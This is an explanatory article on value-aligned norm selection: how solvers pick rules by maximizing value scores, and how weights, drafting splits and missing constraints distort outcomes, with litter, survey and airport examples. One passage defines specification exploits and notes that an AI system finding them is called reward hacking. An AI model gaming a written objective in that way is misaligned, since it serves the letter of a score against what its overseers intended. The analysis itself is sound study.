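# Choosing rules by maximizing value scores, and how solvers exploit the scores

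## How a solver chooses rules from value scores

In artificial intelligence research, value-aligned norm selection is the problem of choosing, from a list of possible rules for a society, the subset that best serves the society's moral values. The society may be a city or a group of interacting programs. Researchers, many of them at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Catalonia, treat the choice as a calculation. People score how well each rule serves each value and how much each value matters, and a computer program finds the set of rules with the highest total. Planners have used the same general approach since the 1940s for diets, bomber fleets, medical treatments and school timetables. In all these uses, the program maximizes the score people wrote down, which sometimes differs from the one they intended.

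A *norm* is a rule that obliges, permits or forbids an action for some group of agents, for example "dog owners must keep their dogs on a lead in the park". *Candidate norms* are the norms the program may choose from. A *value* is something a society thinks worth pursuing, such as equality or safety. A *promotion score* is a number, usually from -1 to 1, that measures how far a norm promotes a value (above zero) or demotes it (below zero). A *value weight*, also called relevance or utility, is a number that measures how much a value counts relative to the others.

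### The general problem

Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2023), in *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, put the problem most cleanly. Their options are spending proposals, but the formula works just as well for norms. Give each candidate norm i a variable xᵢ that equals 1 if the norm is chosen and 0 if not. Write p(i,v) for the promotion score of norm i on value v, and w(v) for the weight of v. Then:

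maximize Σᵢ Σᵥ xᵢ · p(i,v) · w(v)

subject to xᵢ + xⱼ ≤ 1 for every incompatible pair of norms i and j

with every xᵢ in {0, 1}

The top line is the *objective*, the formula to maximize. The line below it is a *constraint*, a condition that every acceptable solution must meet, whatever its score. Choosing both norms in an incompatible pair would give a sum of 2, which breaks the constraint, so no acceptable solution contains both. A spending limit is another constraint. The *solver* is the program that searches the allowed options for the one with the highest objective value. CPLEX and Gurobi are two commercial solvers.

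People need a solver because each added norm doubles the number of possible selections, and fifty norms allow more than a thousand trillion. *Automating decision making to help establish norm-based regulations* (Lopez-Sanchez, Serramia and colleagues, 2017) showed that picking the largest compatible set of norms is NP-hard even when no values are involved, so no known method is fast on every instance.

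In an invented example, a town considers two norms for a park. Norm A forbids everyone from entering after 10 p.m., and norm B permits everyone to use the park all night. The town gives quiet a weight of 3 and freedom a weight of 2. Norm A scores 0.8 on quiet and -0.5 on freedom, and norm B scores -0.4 on quiet and 0.9 on freedom.

- A alone: 0.8 × 3 - 0.5 × 2 = 1.4
- B alone: -0.4 × 3 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.6
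- A and B together: 1.4 + 0.6 = 2.0, which the constraint rules out

The solver returns A, even though the option with the highest total of the three is a contradiction, in which the park is both closed and open at midnight. The objective does not penalize the contradiction, so only the constraint excludes it.

### From arguments to totals

The language of promoting and demoting values comes from value-based argumentation, in which Trevor Bench-Capon, Katie Atkinson and others modelled how people argue about what to do when they rank values differently. According to the summary of that work in *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), a move in an argument promotes a value, demotes it or does not affect it. One scheme labels each change from one state of the world to another in this way, so that people can reason openly about plans and the values behind them.

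Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues adapted Bench-Capon's definitions to pick norms from a list. They assumed a strict ranking of a society's values and gave each value a weight one greater than the sum of all lower values' weights, so four values get 1, 2, 4 and 8. A norm either supported a value or did not. The three parts of their objective were value support, cost and the number of norms a selection represents.

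A year later, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, introduced scores from -1 to 1 and allowed rankings with ties and gaps. If an authority could not say which of two values mattered more, random numbers filled the gap, so chance could decide which value got the larger weight. On generated problems with 5,000 norms and randomly attached values, the solver CPLEX took a median of 227 seconds, compared with 199 seconds without values. Every promotion score in those runs was 1, so they show that the method is fast enough but not whether it picks good rules. The team suggested using it for Parlement et Citoyens, a French website whose consultations had produced 1,411 proposed articles of law by November 2017.

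The 1,411 articles would need scores, and Sierra and colleagues object that the 2018 method takes scores as given. They instead score the states of the world that a norm leads to. For each value, a person's preference between two states is a number from -1 to 1. For example, someone who values equality between men and women prefers a state with equal pay. A norm changes which states follow from which actions. Its alignment with a value is the average preference over every step of every path that can occur once the norm is in force, or over a random sample of paths when there are too many to list.

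Tying the score to consequences is an improvement, but it moves the guesswork to the preferences between states, which someone still has to supply. Sierra's team did not define a function to derive those preferences from facts, leaving that to future work. In *Measuring Value Alignment*, Barez and Torr (2023) restated the measure as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step choice, and wrote that it still lacked empirical validation. In their example, a car that must always drive slowly starts safe and stays safe, and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. "Drive fast when safe" scores about -0.22. The ordering is right, but a norm gets no credit for preserving something good because the measure averages changes.

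### Why write the values down at all?

In the doctoral thesis *Value-aligned norm selection*, Serramia Amoros (2021) starts from the observation that legislators may have ethics in mind when they make rules but seldom state their values explicitly. Once someone writes the values down, other people can read and dispute them. Serramia and colleagues add in their budgeting paper that a government can use stated values to explain its decisions. For example, it can justify spending on public transport by saying that better transport promotes environmentalism, and voters can check that reason. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) makes a similar case for open methods of combining values, because they let people see how much their own values counted. A solver can also compute with explicit values, which it cannot do with a legislator's unspoken sense of what is right.

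It is less clear how much of a value's meaning the numbers preserve. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) criticize earlier systems for treating values as mere labels. They propose that humans define each value as concrete goals for a given setting, which keeps humans in complete control of what the value means. Gender equality at work, for example, becomes equal pay and advancement for equal work. Their criticism applies to the general formula above. If a norm scores 0.7 on equality, the solver uses the 0.7, and the word "equality" has no effect on the result. Serramia Amoros also concedes that a decision maker may find such numbers hard to give, so part of the thesis develops methods that need only rankings or graded labels. Another part computes promotion scores from judgements of how good or bad it is to do, or not do, the action a norm regulates.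 This approach was published in 2023, with a litter rule and a European survey as its examples.

### Whose values, and has anyone used them?

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 concerns how to obtain a society's values. Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, argue that this is harder than combining ordinary preferences. Two people may both rank security first but define it differently, so that one wants widespread gun ownership and the other wants strict gun control. A consensus would then rank security first but define it in a way that neither accepts. Even with shared definitions, the choice of parameter is a moral decision, because it determines whether to minimize the total distance between the consensus and everyone's own value systems, which mostly ignores outliers, or the largest single distance, which favours them.

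Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, seek agreement within groups rather than a single consensus. They took value systems that other researchers had estimated for 876 participants in a 2020 consultation on energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality, and grouped people only if their values were close enough. They got 45, 8, 3 or 1 groups, depending on how much disagreement they allowed. With eight groups, one group's favourite policy, becoming the sustainable energy provider for the Netherlands, was another group's least preferred, a conflict that a single set of weights would have hidden.

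Other researchers want to learn value systems from what people choose, as in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) and *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The gap they are trying to fill remains, since *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) finds that several approaches do not clearly specify how they obtain or represent their moral values.

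The method is most likely to be used in participatory budgeting, in which residents propose projects and vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Barcelona runs its process on Decidim, an online participation platform. For the 2020-23 round, Decidim's *The first participatory budgets in the city* (2026) lists 30 million euros, 1,982 proposals and 76 projects selected. Serramia and colleagues reran that round after the fact. They set each value's weight to its share of the city's spending, so social welfare, with 403 million euros out of 2,066 million, got 0.195. A proposal scored 1 on a value if the city had filed it under the matching category and 0 otherwise. They then looked for selections of proposals that did well on both votes and value alignment.

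In the district of Sants, the city funded proposals in order of votes, which paid for five of them. Those five collected 60% of the votes that the best affordable selection could have collected, and 24% of the highest possible alignment. One of the team's compromise solutions reached 98% and 91%. Including values in the objective accounts for only four points of the gain in alignment. A solver that maximizes votes alone already reaches 87%, because it funds eleven mostly cheaper proposals instead of the city's five.

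Barcelona City Council helped fund Serramia Amoros's research through a project on AI for Decidim, and López Sánchez, in *Towards ethical participatory budgeting*, offered the platform's community a talk on the method. But none of these works reports that a public body has used a value-aligned solver to make a decision. In 2025, Abia and colleagues were still presenting participatory budgets as an intended use. Barcelona City Council's *Participatory Budgets to transform 76 citizen initiatives into real projects* (2025) reports that 48,796 residents cast 211,812 votes in the final stage of the city's next round in May of that year, and it doesn't mention value scores.

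### Where a fault can lie

A *specification exploit* is a solution that scores well because of a flaw in the written objective or constraints, but that the people who wrote them would reject. When an AI system finds one during training or while doing a task, this is usually called reward hacking. The flaw can be in the numbers, in the list of options that the objective adds up, or in the constraints, and correcting a flaw in one of these places does not correct flaws in the others.

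Errors in the weights can change which rules the solver chooses. In the park example, raising the weight of freedom from 2 to 2.6 makes the solver open the park all night, and few people could say with confidence which figure is right. The Barcelona weights give healthcare 0.012, slightly less than sport at 0.014. Catalonia's regional government runs the health service, so the city's own budget includes little for it. The method turns that low spending into a low weight, although the spending reflects an administrative arrangement rather than a moral preference.

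The way a list divides up proposals can distort the result even when every score looks reasonable. If the all-night permission is split into three norms, for weekdays, Saturdays and Sundays, and each gets the original's scores, together they total 1.8 and beat the closing rule at 1.4, although the policy is the same. Serramia and colleagues assume in a footnote that no two proposals on the list could sensibly be merged, since dividing a proposal could change its alignment. The assumption matters in their data, where pedestrianising one street in Sants for 200,000 euros and redeveloping a square for 1.3 million both score 0.195, so a square submitted in two halves would count double.

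Constraints fail mostly when someone leaves out an incompatible pair. Every such pair has to be declared, and a list of 1,000 norms has 499,500 pairs to check. In 2018, Serramia and colleagues left the automatic discovery of such relations to future work. If the town clerk forgets to declare that the two park norms conflict, the solver returns both, because it only compares total scores and their combined 2.0 is higher than the 1.4 for the better norm alone.

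## A litter rule and a European survey: numbers made from a ranking

The park example took the promotion scores and value weights as given. *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms* (Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2023) computes the scores from judgements about actions and the weights from a ranking of values, so a legislator can say that civility matters more than timeliness without saying how much more. The solver still needs numerical weights, which a formula generates from the ranking. In the paper's litter example, the choice of formula determines which rule wins.

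### From judging actions to scoring norms

The team takes from ethics the idea that a norm serves a value through the action it regulates. If cleaning up is good from the standpoint of civility, then a duty to clean up promotes civility and a ban on cleaning up demotes it. Each value therefore has two *judgement functions*. For an action a, α⁺(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to perform the action and α⁻(a) measures how praiseworthy it is to skip it, both on a scale from -1 to 1, where negative numbers stand for blame. The two numbers cannot have the same sign (formally, α⁺(a) · α⁻(a) ≤ 0), because it would make no sense to praise people both for doing something and for not doing it.

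A *promotion function* then turns the judgements into a promotion score for each norm. Many functions would meet the team's conditions, one of which is that norms about a neutral action must score 0. The team proposes a linear one:

- obliging a scores (α⁺(a) - α⁻(a)) / 2
- permitting a scores k · (α⁺(a) - α⁻(a)) / 2, where k is a fraction from 0 to 1
- forbidding a scores (α⁻(a) - α⁺(a)) / 2

A duty earns the full score of 1 only if performing the action is wholly praiseworthy and skipping it is wholly blameworthy. The decision maker chooses k, which sets how much permissions count relative to duties. When k is 0, the solver ignores permissions, and when k is 1, allowing an action counts as much as requiring it.

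The weights come from a ranking of the values, with ties allowed. Unlike the 2018 method, this one requires a ranking without gaps, because filling gaps would take arbitrary assumptions. It converts the ranking into weights with the doubling formula from 2017 (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). With these weights, a norm that promotes the top value and demotes all the others equally strongly still has a positive total, but the other values can outweigh the top one when a solver sums over many norms.

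Serramia and colleagues write that there is no universal formula for turning a ranking into weights. They require only that equally ranked values get equal weights and that higher-ranked values get larger ones, and they offer doubling as an example. The sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 10, 100, 1000 would also qualify.

### Three rules for litter

The example is a simulated game in which agents walk from one point to another and find garbage in their way. They can kick it aside, which is quick, or carry it to a bin. The three candidate norms are a duty to clean up garbage that blocks the agent's way (the narrow duty), a duty to clean up all the garbage the agent sees (the broad duty), and a permission to kick garbage aside (the kicking permission). The solver may choose at most one, because the kicking permission is incompatible with both duties and the broad duty makes the narrow one redundant.

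The team judges the actions against two values, civility and timeliness, and ranks civility first. That gives weights of 2 and 1. With k set to 1, the numbers are:

| Norm | Civility: perform / skip | Timeliness: perform / skip | Score on civility | Score on timeliness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow duty | 0.8 / 0 | -0.5 / 0.5 | 0.4 | -0.5 | 0.3 |
| Broad duty | 1 / 0 | -1 / 1 | 0.5 | -1 | 0 |
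| Kicking permission | -1 / 1 | 1 / -1 | -1 | 1 | -1 |

The solver picks the narrow duty. The team praises cleaning up litter but treats walking past it as neutral, because the garbage isn't the agent's property. The formula averages these two judgements, so both duties score only half as much on civility as they would from the praise alone.

The paper gives totals for this one pair of weights. The calculation that follows is not in it. Keep the weight of timeliness at 1 and write r for the weight of civility. The totals are then:

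- narrow duty: 0.4r - 0.5
- broad duty: 0.5r - 1
- kicking permission: 1 - r

| Weight of civility | What the solver enacts |
|---|---|
| Between 1 and 1.25 | Nothing, because every norm has a negative total |
| Between 1.25 and 5 | The narrow duty |
| Above 5 | The broad duty |

The paper lists only single norms as acceptable answers here, but an empty selection breaks none of its constraints. Every weight in the table puts civility above timeliness, so all three answers are consistent with the ranking. The ranking alone rules out only the kicking permission. The rest of the result depends on the doubling formula, which sets r to 2. If the formula had multiplied by ten at each rank, the answer would have been the broad duty.

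Doubling also lets values unrelated to litter change which duty wins. Suppose the society also cares about privacy and tradition, ranks both between civility and timeliness, and judges that none of the three norms affects them. Civility now gets 8 and timeliness still gets 1. The narrow duty totals 2.7 and the broad duty 3.0, so agents must now clean up everything they see. If the society instead ranks privacy and tradition below timeliness, civility gets 8, timeliness gets 4, and the narrow duty wins again. The society's judgments about litter and its ranking of civility above timeliness are the same in all of these versions.

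### Why a ranking is too little to go on

Decision analysis, the study of how to make complicated choices systematically, has a large literature on where weights should come from. In *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, Keeney (2002) defines a value trade-off as how much must be gained on one objective to make up for achieving less on another. A ranking doesn't include this amount. The amount also depends on how far apart the options are, which people have no reason to think about when they rank values in the abstract.

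The UK government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, illustrates this with a family buying a car. If all the cars on the list are about equally safe, safety does little to distinguish them, so its weight should be much lower than that of other factors, even if the family considers safety important. The guidance says that analysts must not derive weights from importance alone.

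The litter example has the same structure. The two duties differ by only 0.1 on civility and by 0.5 on timeliness, and the ratio of those differences is the switching point of 5. To choose between the duties, a society has to decide whether clearing everything in sight, rather than only what blocks the way, is worth the extra delay. Someone can rank civility well above timeliness and still think the extra clearing isn't worth the delay.

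Analysts use *swing weighting* to answer that kind of question. They ask people to imagine each criterion moving from its worst level to its best and to say which swing matters most. The criterion with that swing gets 100, and people rate the others against it, so a swing that matters half as much gets 50. The analysts then rescale the weights to add up to 1. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, says that weighting criteria by their names and perceived importance is invalid and a frequent mistake of inexperienced practitioners.

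Experimental evidence suggests that people do not make the correction on their own. *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models* reports two experiments comparing direct ratings of importance with trade-off questions and swing weights. Other things being equal, a criterion should get more weight when the options span a wider range on it. The weights from direct ratings did not change with that range.

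The Government Analysis Function notes, however, that people tend to give the same order of preference when asked again, whereas their direct ratings of how strongly they prefer one thing to another are less repeatable. In its easiest technique, people therefore give an order first and strengths afterwards. Serramia's team collects only the order, which by that standard is the more reliable half of the information. But weights are valid only if they express strength of preference, and the formula produces strengths that nobody gave.

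One modest fix is to report the range of weights over which an answer holds. The UK government recommends testing results this way. In its worked example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5 when the four criteria have weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 percent, but C beats A by 83 to 82.5 when the weights are 20, 60, 10 and 10 percent. The winner changes even though the second criterion has the largest weight and the first has the next largest in both cases.

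In such a report, the result for the litter rule would be that the narrow duty wins as long as civility counts for between 1.25 and 5 times as much as timeliness. This range is much more useful to a town council than a total of 0.3 alone, because the council can see what it would have to believe to reach a different answer.

The council could also infer its weights from residents' choices between options. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, people need only compare options by how well they align with a value, and a function then combines the values into a single order. If the scores are right, a resident who prefers the narrow duty to the broad one has shown that r is below 5. With three norms, this amounts to asking residents for the answer. The method would be useful if a few dozen comparisons could settle the weights for hundreds of norms.

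### Sweden, Albania and the Czech Republic

The litter numbers are invented. For a test on real data, Serramia and colleagues used 2017 answers from the European Values Study, which has asked people across Europe about their values roughly every nine years since 1981. Two of the four candidate norms permit or forbid adoption by homosexual couples, and the other two permit or forbid divorce when it is justified. The two values are religion and permissiveness.

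The weights come from a question about how important religion is in the respondent's life. The share of people who called it important became the weight of religion, and the share who did not became the weight of permissiveness. The team did not need the doubling formula because the shares are already numbers.

The judgements come from two other questions. One asked how much people agree that homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples, on a scale from 1 to 5. The other asked whether divorce can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The team rescaled the answers to both questions to run from -1 to 1. The religious respondents' average answer became the judgement of religion, and everyone else's average became the judgement of permissiveness.

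| Country | Weight of religion | Religion on adoption | Religion on divorce | Weight of permissiveness | Permissiveness on adoption | Permissiveness on divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Albania | 0.72 | -0.64 | -0.33 | 0.28 | -0.58 | -0.18 |
| Czech Republic | 0.22 | -0.09 | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.32 |

The survey had no questions about not adopting or not divorcing, so the team assumed that not performing an action deserves exactly the opposite judgement to performing it. With k again at 1, the score for permitting an action then equals its judgement in the table, and the score for banning it is the negative of that judgement.

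| Country | Permit adoption | Forbid adoption | Permit divorce | Forbid divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 0.56 | -0.56 | 0.70 | -0.70 |
| Albania | -0.62 | 0.62 | -0.29 | 0.29 |
| Czech Republic | 0.07 | -0.07 | 0.25 | -0.25 |

The method selects norms that permit both actions in Sweden and the Czech Republic and forbid both in Albania. The team concludes that these norms would better align with the participants' values in each country.

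The values have very little effect on the result of this calculation. In Albania, 72% of respondents are religious, so the solver multiplies the average answer of religious respondents by 0.72, multiplies everyone else's by 0.28, and adds the two. Apart from rounding and missing responses, the total is the average answer of the whole sample, and splitting the sample by any other trait, such as shoe size, would give the same total. The method therefore recommends permitting adoption wherever the average respondent leans towards agreeing that homosexual couples are as good parents as others, and forbidding it wherever the average respondent leans towards disagreeing.

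The divorce result depends on where the scale puts zero. Albania's score of -0.29 corresponds to an average answer of about 4.2 on the original scale from 1 to 10, which is below the midpoint of 5.5 but well above "never". Someone who answers 4 presumably thinks divorce is sometimes justified, and could support a law that permits it in those cases. But the method forbids divorce even when it is justified, because it turns any average below 5.5 into a negative score for permission, which counts as a positive score for a ban. The Government Analysis Function warns that only differences between scores are meaningful on scales whose end points are arbitrary. Here the sign of the score determines the law, and the method would have permitted divorce in Albania if zero had been set at 4.

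### What "permissiveness" means

In the Albanian data, the value labelled "permissiveness" scores -0.58 on allowing same-sex couples to adopt. This seems odd mostly because of the label. The score is the average opinion of Albanians who told the survey that religion was not important to them, and someone can be indifferent to religion and still disapprove of such adoptions.

The mismatch also occurs outside Albania. *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment* (Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues, 2022), which has several of the same authors, applied the same procedure to 34 countries. By a count from its table, "permissiveness" has a negative score on adoption in 18 of them. In Azerbaijan, that score is slightly more negative than the one for religiosity, at -0.85 against -0.83.

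Serramia and colleagues considered calling the value secularism but kept "permissiveness" because the term relates to sexual freedom and the survey questions concern homosexual couples and divorce. They attribute the differences between countries to how societies interpret a value, and remark that Swedes' interpretation of religion is more favourable to both actions than Albanians' interpretation of permissiveness. This stretches the word a long way, because if an interpretation of permissiveness can favour banning things, it is hard to see what evidence would show that the survey had measured something else.

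The label is still in use. In 2026, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues reused the survey-based value systems and split the countries into two groups, one leaning towards religiosity and the other towards permissiveness. They write that the religious group rates adoption and divorce more highly than the permissive group. The country scores show the opposite, so the labels appear to have been swapped. The calculation could not have exposed such a mistake, because it does not depend on the groups' names.

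Abia and colleagues, including Serramia, suggest that when people hold opposing views of what a value means, they should either all use one agreed definition or split the value into two with different names.

Suppose we define permissiveness accurately for Albania, so that permitting either action scores 1 on it, whoever is answering, and we leave every other number unchanged. This corrects only one of the two recommendations. Permitting divorce now totals 0.04, barely enough to remove the ban on divorce, but permitting adoption totals -0.18, so the ban on adoption stays.

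### Rights as constraints

The adoption ban survives because the program's constraints exclude only contradictory and redundant norms. No constraint protects a person from a norm that most people favour, so the majority's judgement, encoded in the scores, becomes the recommended law.

Serramia and colleagues present the survey study as a proof of concept and write that discussing its values and assumptions thoroughly is outside the paper's scope. They add that the general method would still apply if some assumptions needed changing. They acknowledge, among other limitations, that the approach is "inherently utilitarian", with the risks that critics of utilitarianism have long described, and that eliciting value systems is still an open problem. Lera-Leri's team also says that its study is a simplified illustration and offers no realistic insight into European values.

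So it would be unfair to treat the Albanian result as policy advice. But these replies mostly concern the inputs, and even with a perfect survey of Albanian opinion, the method would still produce the ban if most Albanians favoured it strongly enough.

One possible safeguard in the paper is its assumption that the decision maker lists only beneficial norms. A decision maker who followed this assumption might never have listed a ban on adoption, but the paper's own example includes one.

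Changing how the method combines opinions does not reliably help either. When a minority needs protecting, Abia and colleagues recommend minimizing the largest distance to anyone's view rather than the total distance (the utilitarian option). Their example is a proposal to replace stairs with ramps, which matters a lot to a few residents but would rarely win a vote.

Lera-Leri and colleagues tried both options on their 34 countries. When they weighted countries by population, the utilitarian consensus was slightly in favour of adoption, at 0.007 for religiosity and 0.187 for permissiveness. The version they call egalitarian was against it, at -0.158 and -0.077. Minimizing the largest distance pulls the result towards the midpoint between the two most extreme positions, and some of the extreme countries are the most hostile to adoption. The method is fair to countries with unusual opinions,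 but the calculation has no group for same-sex couples who want to adopt.

Reporting the range of weights does not help here either, although it was useful for the litter rule. In Albania both groups of respondents oppose adoption, so the ban wins at every weighting of the two values, as does the ban on divorce. The only fragile recommendation among the three countries is the Czech permission to adopt, which would flip if the weight of religion rose from 0.22 to above 0.57. A reader who took robustness as a sign of quality would trust the Albanian bans more than the Czech permission.

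The more direct fix is to make the right a constraint that must hold whatever the scores are. Decision analysts already do something similar. The Government Analysis Function lets practitioners set an absolute minimum on a criterion and screen out any option below it, because a good score on one criterion can otherwise make up for a terrible score on another in a weighted total. The UK government has officials discard any option that fails a critical success factor before they weigh the rest.

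The wording of the constraint matters. If Albania's program may not select the ban on adoption, the solver selects no norm on adoption at all, because permission scores -0.62 and selecting neither scores 0. Whether a same-sex couple could adopt would then depend on other laws. A minimum score for permissiveness would be worse. In the Albanian data, the ban scores 0.58 on permissiveness and the permission scores -0.58, so a rule that no norm may demote permissiveness would exclude the permission and keep the ban.

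The constraint that works requires the permission by setting the variable for "permit adoption" to 1. The incompatibility constraint then rules out the ban. Albania's best total falls from 0.91, with both bans in force, to -0.33, with adoption permitted and divorce still forbidden. Protecting divorce as well requires a second constraint and lowers the total to -0.91. Someone has to decide which rights to protect this way, and the survey results can't be the basis for that choice, because the protections are meant to hold even when the results go against them.

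## Border control: many minor rules outscore the preferred value

In the litter example the solver could choose only one norm, so it never compared one norm's score with the combined score of several smaller norms. That comparison does arise in an airport example that Maite Lopez-Sanchez, Marc Serramia and their co-authors used in papers from 2017, 2018 and 2020. An authority is choosing rules for a border, and its society prefers free movement to safety. One candidate norm lets everyone cross freely. The others require travellers to show documents, fill in forms or pass checks. The team's answer changed as it revised the norms, the constraints and the formula.

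| Version | Candidate norms | Obligations declared incompatible with free crossing | Choice the team reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 2 of 4 | Free crossing plus a form for one group |
| 2018 | 5 | 2 of 4 | Free crossing plus a form for one group |
| 2020, older formula | 7 | 6 of 6 | Three safety obligations |
| 2020, new formula | 7 | 6 of 6 | Free crossing alone |

### Three against two

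Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2020) give the clearest version in *A Qualitative Approach to Composing Value-Aligned Norm Systems*, where they use it to criticize their own earlier method. Free crossing promotes free movement. Six obligations promote safety: show an ID, show a passport, pass a security check, and fill in a customs form, which counts as three obligations because there are separate versions for everyone, for foreigners and for locals.

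Free crossing is incompatible with all six obligations. The ID and the passport are interchangeable, so the solver may choose only one of them. It may also choose only one version of the form, because the form for everyone makes the other two redundant, and those two together are equivalent to it. The solver can therefore choose at most three obligations: a document, the security check and a form.

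The older formula gives free movement a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1. Free crossing therefore scores 2, while the passport, the security check and the form score 3 together. The solver chooses the three safety rules even though the society prefers free movement. Serramia and colleagues report this result and conclude that the formula favours values supported by many norms.

The cause is a property of the value total that Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues proved in a 2017 lemma. The total is monotonic, meaning that adding a norm to a set always raises its total. Every norm supports at least one value and every value has a weight of at least 1, so each extra norm adds at least 1. This is reasonable when the norms on a list are all beneficial and none excludes another. When they do exclude each other, the solver's choice depends on the number of norms in each set as well as the values they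 support.

Even with doubling weights, three norms for the second value outscore one norm for the first, because the top value weighs only twice as much as the next one, however many values the society has.

At the airport, free crossing wins only if free movement has more than three times the weight of safety. The 2018 formula included a random number in every weight, so the result would have depended on chance. If the random numbers are drawn uniformly, free movement gets more than three times the weight of safety in one case out of four.

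As with the two litter duties, the ranking still leaves the society to decide whether free crossing is worth more to it than a document check, a security check and a customs form together. The formula also treats the third check as adding as much safety as the first, which is doubtful at a border where officers have already seen everyone's passport.

### Winning by drafting

In the park example, splitting one norm into three changed the winner. Drafters on both sides can do the same at the airport. If the list contains only free crossing, the passport and the security check, the two sides tie at 2. A drafter who favours safety can split the security check into a bag scan and a body scan, which raises the safety side to 3 although travellers go through the same procedure. A drafter who favours free movement can respond by splitting free crossing into permission to enter and permission to leave,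 which raises that side to 4.

The redundancy constraints prevent some of this. In the 2020 example, splitting the customs form into one for foreigners and one for locals gains nothing, because the solver cannot choose both. But that constraint exists only because a general form for everyone is also on the list. If a drafter submits the two partial forms without the general form, the solver can choose both, and the safety side totals 4 instead of 3 for the same paperwork.

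The budgeting paper's assumption that no two items could sensibly be merged would rule out such splits, but applying it requires judgement. A bag scan and a body scan are arguably two rules, since an airport could have either without the other.

### Ranking sets instead of adding scores

The 2020 repair uses only the ranking of values and a list of which norms promote which value. It has four steps.

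1. *Rank groups of norms.* Each value has a group of norms that promote it, and the groups take the order of the values. The group containing only free crossing comes first, and the group of six obligations comes second.
2. *Rank single norms.* The team uses lex-cel, short for lexicographic excellence, a method from social choice theory (the study of how to combine preferences). It counts how often a norm appears in the first group, then in the second, and compares the counts from the left, as a dictionary compares words letter by letter. Free crossing has the counts (1, 0) and each obligation has (0, 1). Free crossing therefore ranks first, and the six obligations tie.
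3. *Rank sets of norms.* A new method, anti-lex-cel, counts how many norms of each rank a set contains and again compares from the left. Free crossing alone has (1, 0). The passport, the security check and the form have (0, 3). The first number decides, so free crossing wins.
4. *Write an objective that gives the same order.* Each norm of the lowest rank gets a coefficient of 1. The six obligations could total at most 6, so free crossing gets 7.

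The result is:

maximize 7x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + x₆ + x₇

Here x₁ stands for free crossing. The constraints are unchanged, and the solver returns only free crossing, with a score of 7 against 3. Serramia and colleagues proved that an objective built this way always agrees with the ranking, so nobody has to write out the order of all 128 possible sets.

The new objective is still a weighted sum, but its coefficients now depend on how many norms are on the list. With a hundred safety obligations, the coefficient of free crossing would rise to 101, so splitting lower-ranked norms no longer helps them outscore it. The coefficient of 7 is larger than necessary because it is set to outweigh all six obligations together, and the constraints allow only three at once. Any number above 3 would give the same answer here.

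These coefficients grow quickly. With ten ranks of ten norms each, a norm in the top rank needs a coefficient of about 2.4 billion. Solvers calculate with limited precision, so very long lists could cause numerical problems.

### One norm against any number

If free crossing is the only rule, nobody shows a document, passes a security check or fills in a form. The society said only that it prefers free movement to safety. A society that slightly prefers free movement gets the same border rules as one that doesn't care about safety at all, and would do so even if free crossing excluded a thousand safety rules.

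If the society instead values free movement and safety equally, all seven norms get a coefficient of 1 and the safety side wins by three norms to one. The counting problem therefore remains whenever norms have the same rank, and so does the reward for splitting them. If the society then comes to favour free movement even slightly, the airport goes from three checks to none.

Counting norms within a rank also gives different norms equal weight. When safety comes first, the paper lists two best sets, both of which include the customs form for everyone. But its formula gives six, because a form for locals alone counts as much as a form for everyone, and the solver could return any of them.

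After the repair, a dishonest drafter no longer needs many norms, only one with a plausible link to the top value. The 2020 method records whether a norm promotes a value, but not how strongly, and it leaves demotion for future work. A norm that exempts frequent flyers from the security check promotes free movement only a little, but it would get the same coefficient of 7 as free crossing and would outscore the security check.

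An authority that insists on the security check could fix its variable at 1, which Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues proposed as a way to keep norms already in force. At this airport, that would exclude free crossing, and the solver would return three obligations. The list lacks a compromise, such as a norm that lets citizens cross without documents and is compatible with the security check. If someone added that norm, it and the check would total at least 8, against 7 for free crossing, so even the 2020 method would keep the check. The quality of the answer therefore depends heavily on whether someone thought of the compromise.

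### What the 2021 thesis changed

In his thesis, Serramia Amoros extended the 2020 method to a wider class of problems, which he calls *dominant set selection*. In these problems, a decision maker has to choose a set of candidates, knows which features each candidate has, and can rank the features but not the sets. Examples include admitting students, choosing players for a match and awarding prizes. For the seven airport norms, the extended method gives the same answer as in 2020.

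The thesis adds a precise account of what someone has to believe to accept that answer. It lists four axioms for turning a ranking of single elements into a ranking of sets, and proves that anti-lex-cel is the only method that satisfies all four:

- A set containing one element beats a set containing one lower-ranked element.
- The names of the elements make no difference.
- If a set is at least as good as another, adding elements to it makes it strictly better than the other.
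- If a set beats another, the loser cannot catch up by adding elements that rank below everything in the winning set.

Under the third axiom, adding elements always helps, so the method keeps the monotonicity of 2017, but the fourth axiom limits its effect. Free crossing ranks above each obligation, including the security check, so no number of obligations can outweigh it. Anyone who thinks an airport needs some checks has to reject one of the axioms, most obviously the fourth.

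Serramia Amoros defends the approach as rewarding excellence. He prefers a method in which a single excellent norm always beats any number of mediocre ones, and he adds that the suitability of this criterion depends strongly on the context. It works for a prize, where ten average candidates do not make up for an outstanding one. It is much less suitable for border control, because a security check protects something else the society values and is not a mediocre version of free crossing.

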